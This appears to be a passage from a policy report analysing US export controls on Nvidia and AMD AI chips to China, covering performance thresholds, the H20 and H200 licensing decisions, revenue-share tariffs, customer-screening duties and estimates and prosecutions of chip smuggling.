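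BIS added performance density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into four. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would need a licence. Cutting the design into ten would bring each piece's TPP down to 1,583, below every limit. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which would probably waste much of their computing power.

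The industry helped with this revision. After companies complained that the 2022 rule did not explain what counted as an "operation", BIS worked out the definition of TPP with its technical advisory committee on information systems. Officials took this technical advice without weakening the controls, since the revised rule was clearer and also restricted two Nvidia products.

### The H20

*We cannot let China get these chips* (Martin, 2023) reported that Nvidia responded with three more chips for China. TweakTown identified them as the H20, L20 and L2. The most important, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just 32 below the threshold for the first notice requirement. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the processing power unavailable, so its performance density was only about 2.9, below the other notice requirement's threshold of 3.2. The same TPP on a piece of silicon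 smaller than 740 square millimetres would have required notice.

The H20 was a poor chip for training, with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP. But the 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. Memory bandwidth affects how fast a finished model runs. A chatbot writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. If these take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 could answer a single user about a fifth faster.

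The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once, because it can read the model's numbers once for all of them and then needs more processing power. Even so, the H20 was far more useful than you would expect from its TPP, and it became more useful as developers built models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

The 2023 rule's stated purpose was to control chips for training AI, and limiting processing power was a reasonable way to do that. Officials may therefore have overlooked memory without Nvidia having misled them. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection speed or both.

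### Why designing to the limit is lawful

A company that sells a chip just below a limit has not broken the rule, because the government does not require a licence for that chip. BIS made a similar point in 2023 when a commenter suggested that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. It replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", so they could not replace regulation.

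Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, was less relaxed about it. In December 2023 she told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reported that she wanted the government to be able to tell the industry its security goal. Nvidia replied that it was working with the government and "following the government's clear rules" (Zuhair, 2023, *US Commerce Secretary Says Any AI Chips Designed To Circumvent Restrictions*).

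Nvidia had the better legal argument. A company cannot plan a product that takes years to develop if officials may ban it for falling just within the limit. Its managers also have a duty to shareholders to try to make money within the law. Raimondo's complaint was really about the rule, which her own department had written and could change. The restriction she had threatened to impose "the very next day" came 16 months later, under another president.

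She was right, though, that a company will not pursue the security goal on its own. When a rule limits some properties of a chip, the designer can reduce whichever one customers will miss least and improve the ones the rule leaves out. Nvidia reduced connection speed and kept processing power in 2022, then reduced processing power and kept fast memory and connections in 2023. The company knows from its customers which of these matters most for the models they plan to build, while officials may find out only when the new chip is on sale. Officials could reduce this disadvantage by asking independent engineers, before a rule comes out, to design the best chip it would allow.

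### The limits of January 2026

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's H200 rule, a chip can qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Chips that reach either of these new limits still face a presumption of denial.

The rule names two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well under both limits. The MI325X does about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 20,900, and has a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s. Its TPP is under the limit by less than 1 per cent. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

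Officials apparently chose the 2026 limits to fit chips that the companies already had, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits. That isn't improper in itself, since President Trump had announced that he would allow the H200 "and similar products", as the law firm Covington (2026) put it, and "similar" needed a definition. But a limit chosen this way reflects a decision about products rather than an estimate of how much computing power would be dangerous.

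The 2026 rule reflects lessons from the H20. It limits memory bandwidth, and according to its summary, the new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. It also caps exports of each product to China at half of the total TPP that American customers have received in that product, so the cap for a chip made only for China is zero. The rule sets no limit on connection speed or memory capacity, but exporters must report both.

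### The computer limits of the 1990s

The United States had faced many of the same issues when it controlled exports of whole computers. In the 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table gives the maximum speed of computer that an exporter could generally sell to a civilian buyer in China without an individual licence.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
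|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, under presidents of both parties, and computer makers pressed for the increases. They argued that foreign companies would supply whatever Americans could not, and that a buyer could connect several small machines to get the power of a large one. They could also point out that ordinary products were overtaking the limit. In 1999 Apple used pictures of tanks to advertise a desktop computer, boasting that the American government classified it as a weapon.

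In 1998, GAO examined the evidence for the 1996 increase. The government had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that such computers had become impossible to control. GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for this and did not assess how countries such as China could use the machines for military purposes. The study's main author said the government lacked the data for such an assessment. GAO also found that American companies dominated foreign sales and competed mainly with one another. In 2002, it also criticised the case for the latest increase, which focused on how available the computers were and did not address the fact that the new limit would let countries of concern buy machines they had struggled to build.

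The companies were right that the limits would soon be out of date, and the government has kept raising them. One comment on the 2022 chip rule mentions that a later version of the computer limit was about to rise from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a newer unit. GAO's criticism was about timing, since a computer that everyone will be able to buy in five years may still be worth withholding today. Anyone who claims that foreigners already sell it should name the sellers and the quantities they can deliver. Officials who hear the same argument about Huawei's chips can ask for the same evidence.

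### Choosing a kind of limit

Fixed limits, such as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, are the easiest for companies to follow and for courts and journalists to check. But they encourage companies to design chips that fall just below them, and they become stricter relative to the newest chips as technology improves, which gives companies a reason to lobby for increases.

A government can also choose a fixed limit because it becomes stricter over time. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had used a "sliding scale" to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that this was no longer enough. The new aim was to keep "as large a lead as possible". A fixed limit serves that aim because the gap between the chips China may buy and those Americans can buy grows as faster chips come out.

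A moving limit would instead rise with the best American chip. If China could buy chips with up to a tenth of that chip's TPP, the limit would have been about 1,600 in the H100's time and 3,600 in the B200's. Officials would avoid regular fights over new numbers, but China could buy more powerful chips each time Nvidia released a better one, whether or not Huawei's had improved. A moving limit makes sense if the danger is China catching up, but the limit should stay fixed if the danger is a particular military use that needs a certain amount of computing power. Officials could also tie the limit to the best chip that China makes in quantity, but then they would need reliable figures on Chinese production.

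Another option is broad discretion, with officials deciding about each new chip as it appears. Raimondo was in effect threatening this, and the sudden licence requirement for the H20 was an example of it. Discretion works well against chips designed to fall just under a limit, since there is no fixed limit to design for. But it makes access to officials much more valuable. The administration reversed its H20 decision within three months, after Huang had argued for the chip in the Oval Office, without having to change a published number. The 2023 notice procedure is a more modest form of discretion. If it had covered every data centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more, regardless of density, BIS would have had 25 days to examine the H20 before the first export.

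All of these methods apply to chips individually, but a country's computing power also depends on how many chips it has. Six million H20s have about the same total TPP as 900,000 H200s, though the H20s would need far more electricity and space. A limit on total compute accounts for the number of chips directly. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

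The 50 per cent cap in the 2026 rule is a looser version. Its estimated ceiling of 900,000 H200-equivalents is almost twice the 470,000 that Lewis gives for the world's largest AI data centre. The cap also rises with American sales, so every two H200s sold in the United States allow one more to be sold to China, even though the American sales don't change the security risk. A cap based on an estimate of what China could safely have would be easier to defend, but officials would have to produce that estimate and companies would dispute it.

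Any cap on quantity also requires counting chips. Officials can find a chip's TPP on its data sheet, but they have to get the number sold from the seller's records, which do not include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

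## Deciding on licences

A performance limit determines which chips need a licence, and officials then decide who gets one. Applications normally start with BIS and reach the president only if the departments cannot agree. But President Trump made the two biggest decisions about selling Nvidia's chips to China, to allow sales of the H20 and later the H200, before the licensing staff worked through the applications.

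### The H20 decision

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20s to China, because buyers there might use them in a supercomputer. NPR reported the same day that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. If Huang's access to Trump had won Nvidia a reprieve, the licence requirement ended it.

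BIS imposed the requirement by letter instead of publishing a rule. A letter is quick to issue, and officials can easily undo its effect later by granting the licences while leaving the requirement in place. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell H20s again and said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences.

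The Defense, State and Energy Departments are supposed to review an application before BIS approves it, but Nvidia had been assured of approval while it was still filing. The departments could still object to a particular buyer, but an analyst who thought no Chinese company should have the H20 would have been arguing against the president.

The licences took a few more weeks. The Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing them on 8 August, two days after Huang met Trump again. It also reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump confirmed the deal on 11 August, telling reporters that he had asked Huang for 20 per cent and that Huang had negotiated it down to 15. He also called the H20 obsolete, which was roughly true for training AI models but not for running them.

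Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected at least 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. Those sales had reached only about $50 million by November, so the government's share at 15 per cent would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision

Trump announced the H200 decision on social media on 8 December 2025. He wrote that he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, who had responded positively. The government's share also rose. In a post quoted by ArcaMax, Trump wrote that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America."

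On 19 December, before the new rule came out, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The request was for more computing power than Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2026. The published policy was still a presumption of denial, so Nvidia was evidently relying on the president's announcement.

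BIS published the rule in January, and members of Trump's party objected that week. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes a hearing where lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips would help China's AI industry and armed forces. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China would probably win the race if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely". The rule allows sales only under certain conditions, so whether it is safe depends largely on those conditions.

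### The conditions and who checks them

An applicant must meet nine conditions to qualify for case-by-case review under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the company's certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule does not specify one. The last column of the table therefore shows who is best placed to check.

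| Condition | Who supplies the evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No American customer has to wait longer for any of the company's advanced chips | The chip company | BIS, using the company's order book |
| Production for China takes no factory capacity from chips for American users | The chip company | BIS, with records from the manufacturer, TSMC |
| Exports of the product to China are at most half of American shipments | The chip company | BIS, using export declarations and the company's sales records |
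| No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including by remote access | The chip company | BIS and the other departments, using intelligence |
| The buyer screens its own customers | The Chinese buyer, through the chip company | BIS, mostly on paper |
| The buyer lists remote users from China and seven other places | The Chinese buyer, through the chip company | BIS and the other departments |
| Cloud users do not pass on models trained on the chips without permission | The Chinese buyer, through the chip company | BIS, if the buyer gives it access |
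| The data centre is physically secure | The chip company | BIS, if China allows a visit |
| The chip performs as described | An independent American laboratory | The laboratory, which sends BIS a certificate |

The laboratory is the only outside body that has to check anything, and it checks the chip's performance, which was already the easiest fact to verify. For most of the other conditions, BIS starts with a statement from a company that wants to sell the chips or a Chinese buyer that wants them.

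Nvidia can meet the two supply conditions fairly easily with H200s it has already made. New production is harder to justify, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Nvidia also has to certify that exports will not delay new American orders, but these include orders it has not received yet, so even an honest company can only forecast whether they will be delayed.

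An applicant can also get case-by-case review by promising to send the certification later, as long as it arrives before the chips leave the country. BIS can therefore approve a sale before it sees the main evidence that the sale meets the conditions. The rule's paperwork estimate suggests that BIS did not expect applicants to send much evidence. BIS estimated 28.3 hours for 100 extra applications a year, or about 17 minutes each. Such estimates are often too low, but nobody could document an order book, a factory schedule and a Chinese data centre's security in that time.

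### How the 50 per cent cap works

The cap limits a chip's exports to China and Macau based on its shipments to American customers since it went on sale. The rule's introduction uses the number of units and its binding text uses total TPP, but the result is the same for a single chip model.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to customers in the United States when it applies. It may then export up to 500,000 to China. The cap applies to shipments, not approvals, so BIS could approve sales of 300,000, 250,000 and 150,000 to three companies, for a total of 700,000. Some of those sales will probably fall through. But once Nvidia has exported 480,000, it can export only 20,000 more, even if it has unused licences for 220,000.

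To get a higher cap, Nvidia has to sell more H200s in the United States and then apply again, because American shipments count towards the cap only up to the date of the application. The Tencent request alone would have required 890,000 American sales.

### What BIS approved

Companies rarely learn how officials treat their competitors' applications, and the public almost never does. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the H200 records, which also cover AMD's MI325X. The table gives the figures from J News Network.

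| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sought by Nvidia and AMD | 3,444,160 |
| Approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Approved for Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Approved for Baidu | 43,000 |
| Approved for the carmaker BYD | 4,000 |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips the companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that the process was working. He said BIS did not seem to be granting every request "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

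BIS's approval of only about a quarter of the chips is weaker evidence of careful review than it looks. The approvals came close to the estimated 900,000 H200-equivalents that the 50 per cent cap would allow. The cap would have kept the companies from shipping most of the other 2.6 million chips anyway, so BIS may have refused them for that reason rather than because it doubted the buyers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), highlighted approvals for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. All four buyers named in the table are on the 2026 list, and together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious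 security review.

A company on the list can still receive American chips. The list mainly restricts doing business with the Pentagon, while the H200 rule excludes "military end users", a separate category that BIS applies itself. Inquisitr noted that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. But the Pentagon had listed Tencent, which received the largest of the four approvals, in January 2025, a year before the H200 rule. Tencent has called its listing a mistake. BIS may have agreed, or may have thought that the conditions made the sale safe, but it has not published its reasons.

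According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low. A rating that is the same on every application cannot help a reviewer decide which buyers to investigate. Some of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two firms that Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts. He did not claim to know whether BIS had approved sales to them, and neither firm replied to CNBC's questions.

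Nvidia replied that officials had reviewed its applications for more than six months and approved "limited volumes" under strict conditions. BIS said the release showed its long record of openness with Congress about approvals and rejections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

### What actually shipped

The records describe the approved licences as "approved, not shipped". On 14 July Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler's description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

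Deliveries grew after that. James reported that Tencent and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, were the first to receive chips under China's own import licences, in August. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number BIS had approved.

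Beijing's condition that buyers keep most of their chips outside the mainland is hard to reconcile with the American rule. Washington offers case-by-case review only for users located in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere. Hong Kong satisfies both governments because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China. H200s were already piling up there while Nvidia's customers waited for Chinese import approvals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

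On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, although BIS had not ordered it to stop. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. A company's own decision is much easier to reverse than a government ban. BIS licences normally last four years, so Nvidia could probably resume shipments under its existing approvals unless BIS revokes them.

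### Pressure on the licensing staff

The records show the results of BIS's review but not how BIS reached them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November 2026, reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stanciuc's summary, two of them said Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections.

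Commenting on the licensing records that week, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licence decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". The department said it based its H200 decisions on the January rule, which added significant security requirements. Neither reply contradicts the report, since an official can consult a department and then overrule it.

Pressure to work faster does not prove favouritism. Any manager might have told the staff to hurry, because BIS was short of licensing officers and Nvidia's applications had taken far longer than average. The claim about other departments' objections is more serious, but overruling a department can also be legal, since the chair of the Operating Committee may approve a licence against one department's advice. If Kessler ordered an approval before the case reached the committee, that would be a breach of procedure.

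The right to appeal is not much use when everyone knows what the president wants, because political appointees have to take up an objection and the final appeal is to Trump, who announced the policy. Senior officials may therefore let a doubtful sale go through even if their analysts have good evidence against it.

Congress could compare the departments' written reasons for recommending refusal with the licences that BIS issued. That comparison would be better evidence than anonymous accounts from either side.

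### Charging for permission

The payments raise two legal questions. The first is whether they break Congress's ban on fees "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export licence application. The administration could argue that the 15 per cent payment on H20 sales was not such a fee, because a company that got a licence but sold nothing would pay nothing. But Trump had told reporters that he wanted 20 per cent in return for approving the sales, which makes it hard to argue that the payment was separate from the licence.

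The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which was a poor measure of the harbour services the exporter used. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same weakness. For H20s, the government might have answered that chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China were not exported from an American state.

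For the H200, the administration turned the payment into a 25 per cent import tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The chips become subject to the tariff because the January rule requires a laboratory to test them in the United States and offers case-by-case review only for exports from there. An import tariff is safer than an unwritten deal because it rests on a published order and an existing law. But it is odd to tax the chips as a threat to national security when the government's own rule made the company import them. Importers can also normally reclaim most of a tariff when they re-export the goods, so the arrangement raises little money unless the government withholds that refund.

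The share gives the government a financial stake in its own licensing decisions, because it collects money only on sales it allows. If the tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October, it raised about $600 million, more than two and a half times BIS's annual budget. The money does not go to BIS, so no licensing officer's salary depends on it, and it is tiny compared with the federal budget. It could still appeal to a president who likes to announce payments to the United States. Bessent suggested in August 2025 that the government could extend the H20 arrangement to other industries.

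A defender of the payments could compare them to royalties on oil from public land, since the profit exists only because the government gives permission. The tariff also gives Nvidia a good reason to serve American customers first when chips are scarce. With a gross margin of 75 per cent, the company keeps about $75 from a $100 sale to an American customer but $50 from the same sale to China, if it pays the full tariff.

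But the payment does not reduce the security risk, and officials should not need a payment to approve a harmless sale. A fixed fee covering the cost of testing and inspections would be easier to justify, because it would not rise with the value of the sale.

### Huang's access to the president

Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling less powerful chips was good for national security because it kept China dependent on American technology. Huang kept his standing with the administration even when he was briefly out of his job running Nvidia in November 2026. Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the company's board about his return, Mollman and Feldman reported from Huang's Senate testimony.

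Senators questioned Huang about this relationship on 3 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Hendrix recorded that Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years putting national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that". In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang gave the committee a general answer to this kind of criticism, saying that the government decides the policy and Nvidia's job is to follow it, whatever it is.

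That is a fair description of the legal position, and it is proper for a chief executive to argue for his company's interests. But Huang helped to shape the policy he was complying with, in meetings with the president where no Huawei specialist from an intelligence agency was present to question his figures. BIS's own engineers had no comparable opportunity to speak to the president.

Security officials can reach the president too. Caputo and Curi reported that on 5 November 2026 the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, along with the trade representative, went to the Oval Office to argue for tighter controls on companies suspected of diverting chips. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported them, and then approved the controls over Lutnick's objections. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick earlier that day and did not immediately comment on the rest.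 If the account is accurate, Trump can reject Nvidia's argument when several cabinet members oppose it in person. The account also suggests that another businessman, Musk, had a say. His AI company competes with Chinese developers.

### Trade bargaining with Beijing

Another explanation for both decisions is that the White House used the chips to bargain with China over trade. The evidence is strongest for the H20. In April 2025, China had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July, Lutnick told CNBC, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Bessent also described the H20 restriction as a bargaining chip that the United States had used in talks with China in Geneva and London.

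This explains the timing better than Huang's lobbying does. He was already arguing for the H20 in April, when the administration restricted it. By July he was making much the same case, but Washington now wanted something from Beijing. The lobbying may still have mattered, because it gave Trump a security argument for a concession he wanted to make for other reasons.

The evidence is weaker for the H200. Trump told Xi about the decision himself, and Sacks, then his AI adviser, opposed a chip export bill in Congress. ArcaMax reported that Sacks endorsed a post saying the bill would weaken Trump's ability to position the United States against China. This suggests that Sacks saw the controls partly as a bargaining tool for the president. Lutnick reportedly warned in November 2026 that tighter controls would "start a trade war with China".

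The weakness of the trade explanation is that China restricted purchases of both chips, so it did not seem to want them. Even if the restrictions were only a bargaining tactic, trade talks do not explain why the American government also took a share of American companies' revenue from the sales, since that does nothing to persuade China to sell magnets.

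## Making companies check their customers

Many AI chips have gone to countries where the seller needed no licence. BIS cannot follow every chip to its final user, so the law relies on companies to check their customers, even though a company that checks carefully may lose the sale.

### What the law asks of a seller

BIS can fine a company for exporting a chip without a required licence, even if the company made an honest mistake. But many of a seller's duties depend on what it knew. Until November 2026, for example, Nvidia could sell H100s to a Malaysian company without a licence, unless it knew that the company would send them on to China.

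The export regulations define "knowledge" to include being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided learning more. A sales manager therefore does not protect the company by telling staff not to ask where servers are going.

BIS publishes know-your-customer guidance with a list of "red flags". If a seller sees no red flags, it can normally take the customer's word about who will use the goods. If it notices one, it has to investigate, and it should not ship until it has a satisfactory explanation or a licence. In May 2025, BIS added red flags for AI chips, such as a buyer whose address is residential, or a data centre whose operator cannot show that it has enough power and cooling.

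Suppose a two-year-old company in Malaysia orders 4,000 H100s. Each uses up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw 2.8 megawatts. The seller could ask for the customer's electricity contract and a floor plan. If the customer refuses and the seller ships anyway, prosecutors could use the refusal as evidence that the seller knew the chips were going elsewhere.

The seller also has to find out who owns the customer. The licence requirement applies to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). A seller needs a licence to supply a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chips never leave Singapore.

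Exporters must keep their records for five years. If they discover a violation, they can report it to BIS voluntarily, which usually reduces the penalty substantially. The H200 rule also requires applicants to certify facts about supply and customers. A false certification can itself be a violation, so applicants have a reason to check things they could otherwise have left alone. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) warned clients about the risk of certifying, and doubted that many exporters would have "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

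### From the chipmaker to the tenant

The Wall Street Journal traced one supply chain in November 2025. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in California, which sold servers containing about 2,300 of them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat then rented the computing power to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The arrangement was apparently legal at the time because the chips stayed in Indonesia.

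INF Tech knew the most about what the chips would do, but was the hardest company for American officials to question. Indosat knew INF Tech, its tenant, and Aivres knew Indosat. Nvidia, which understood the chips best and probably earned the most from them, was three steps away from INF Tech. Smuggling chains often include brokers and resellers too. Each company can say that it checked its own customer, even if nobody checked the final user.

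Huang described this chain to senators as "very complicated", according to *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. His statement comes close to the legal test but doesn't address how hard Nvidia looked into its customers.

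Some resale chains start with a sale inside the United States, which is not an export. A CBS News investigation found that some American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The November 2026 rule requires licences for five high-risk countries but exempts customers headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the sales. For those customers, the seller's own checks are still the main protection.

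### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. The paper estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and is seven or eight times the number of H200s that Nvidia probably sold legally to China in the quarter to October 2026.

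Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. First, it listed public allegations of diverted chips, then lowered the figures to account for false claims and failed shipments and raised them to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips in China and multiplied that by how many each sold, which gave about 700,000. It ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs and combined the results, giving more weight to the first method.

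The table compares its results with earlier estimates. The figures are in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

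These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

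The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and officials had found between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, with a middle value of 25 per cent. It based this partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in its list. One involves servers made by Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. If the Megaspeed allegations are false, the listed total would fall by more than a third.

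Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also have innocent causes. China may record a server as Malaysian because a factory there built it, even if it arrived through another country.

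The total amount of smuggled chips is very uncertain, but it is clearly large. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is about three-quarters of what Huawei was expected to produce in 2026.

### The prosecutions

In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table shows four of the main cases, with chip numbers from Epoch AI and dollar values from prosecutors.

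| Case | Alleged method | Amount | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers, New York | A front company in Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Hao Global, Houston | False labels and paperwork | At least $160 million of chips, including failed attempts | The company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | About 1,600 H100s | Prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 |
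| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A property company posing as the buyer | 400 A100s | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |

In another case, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Some of the alleged disguises were simple. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Janford Realtor had never completed a property deal, which a seller could have discovered with a basic check of the company's business. It also reports that a warehouse in the Houston case replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". This happened after the sale, when the original seller could no longer see the boxes.

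In the largest case, prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan general manager and an outside contractor in March 2026. They allege that the three sold servers through a Southeast Asian company that didn't have room for them all, and that most of the servers went on to China. That company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI, the indictment gives only one specific amount for servers that allegedly reached China, $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

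The indictment, as EconoTimes summarises it, describes how the defendants got past inspections. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the inspectors had seen non-working dummies. A recording from that December allegedly shows the contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

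Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The Taiwan manager remains at large. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

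Supermicro says it was a victim. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that an investigation led by two of the company's directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the alleged scheme. The company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies. But in 2024, when the alleged smuggling was already under way and Liaw was on the board, an earlier internal investigation reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion.

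The Supermicro case is the best evidence so far that a company's own checks can fail badly. Supermicro had a compliance team that went and counted servers. If the charges are true, the people the team most needed to watch included one of the company's directors.

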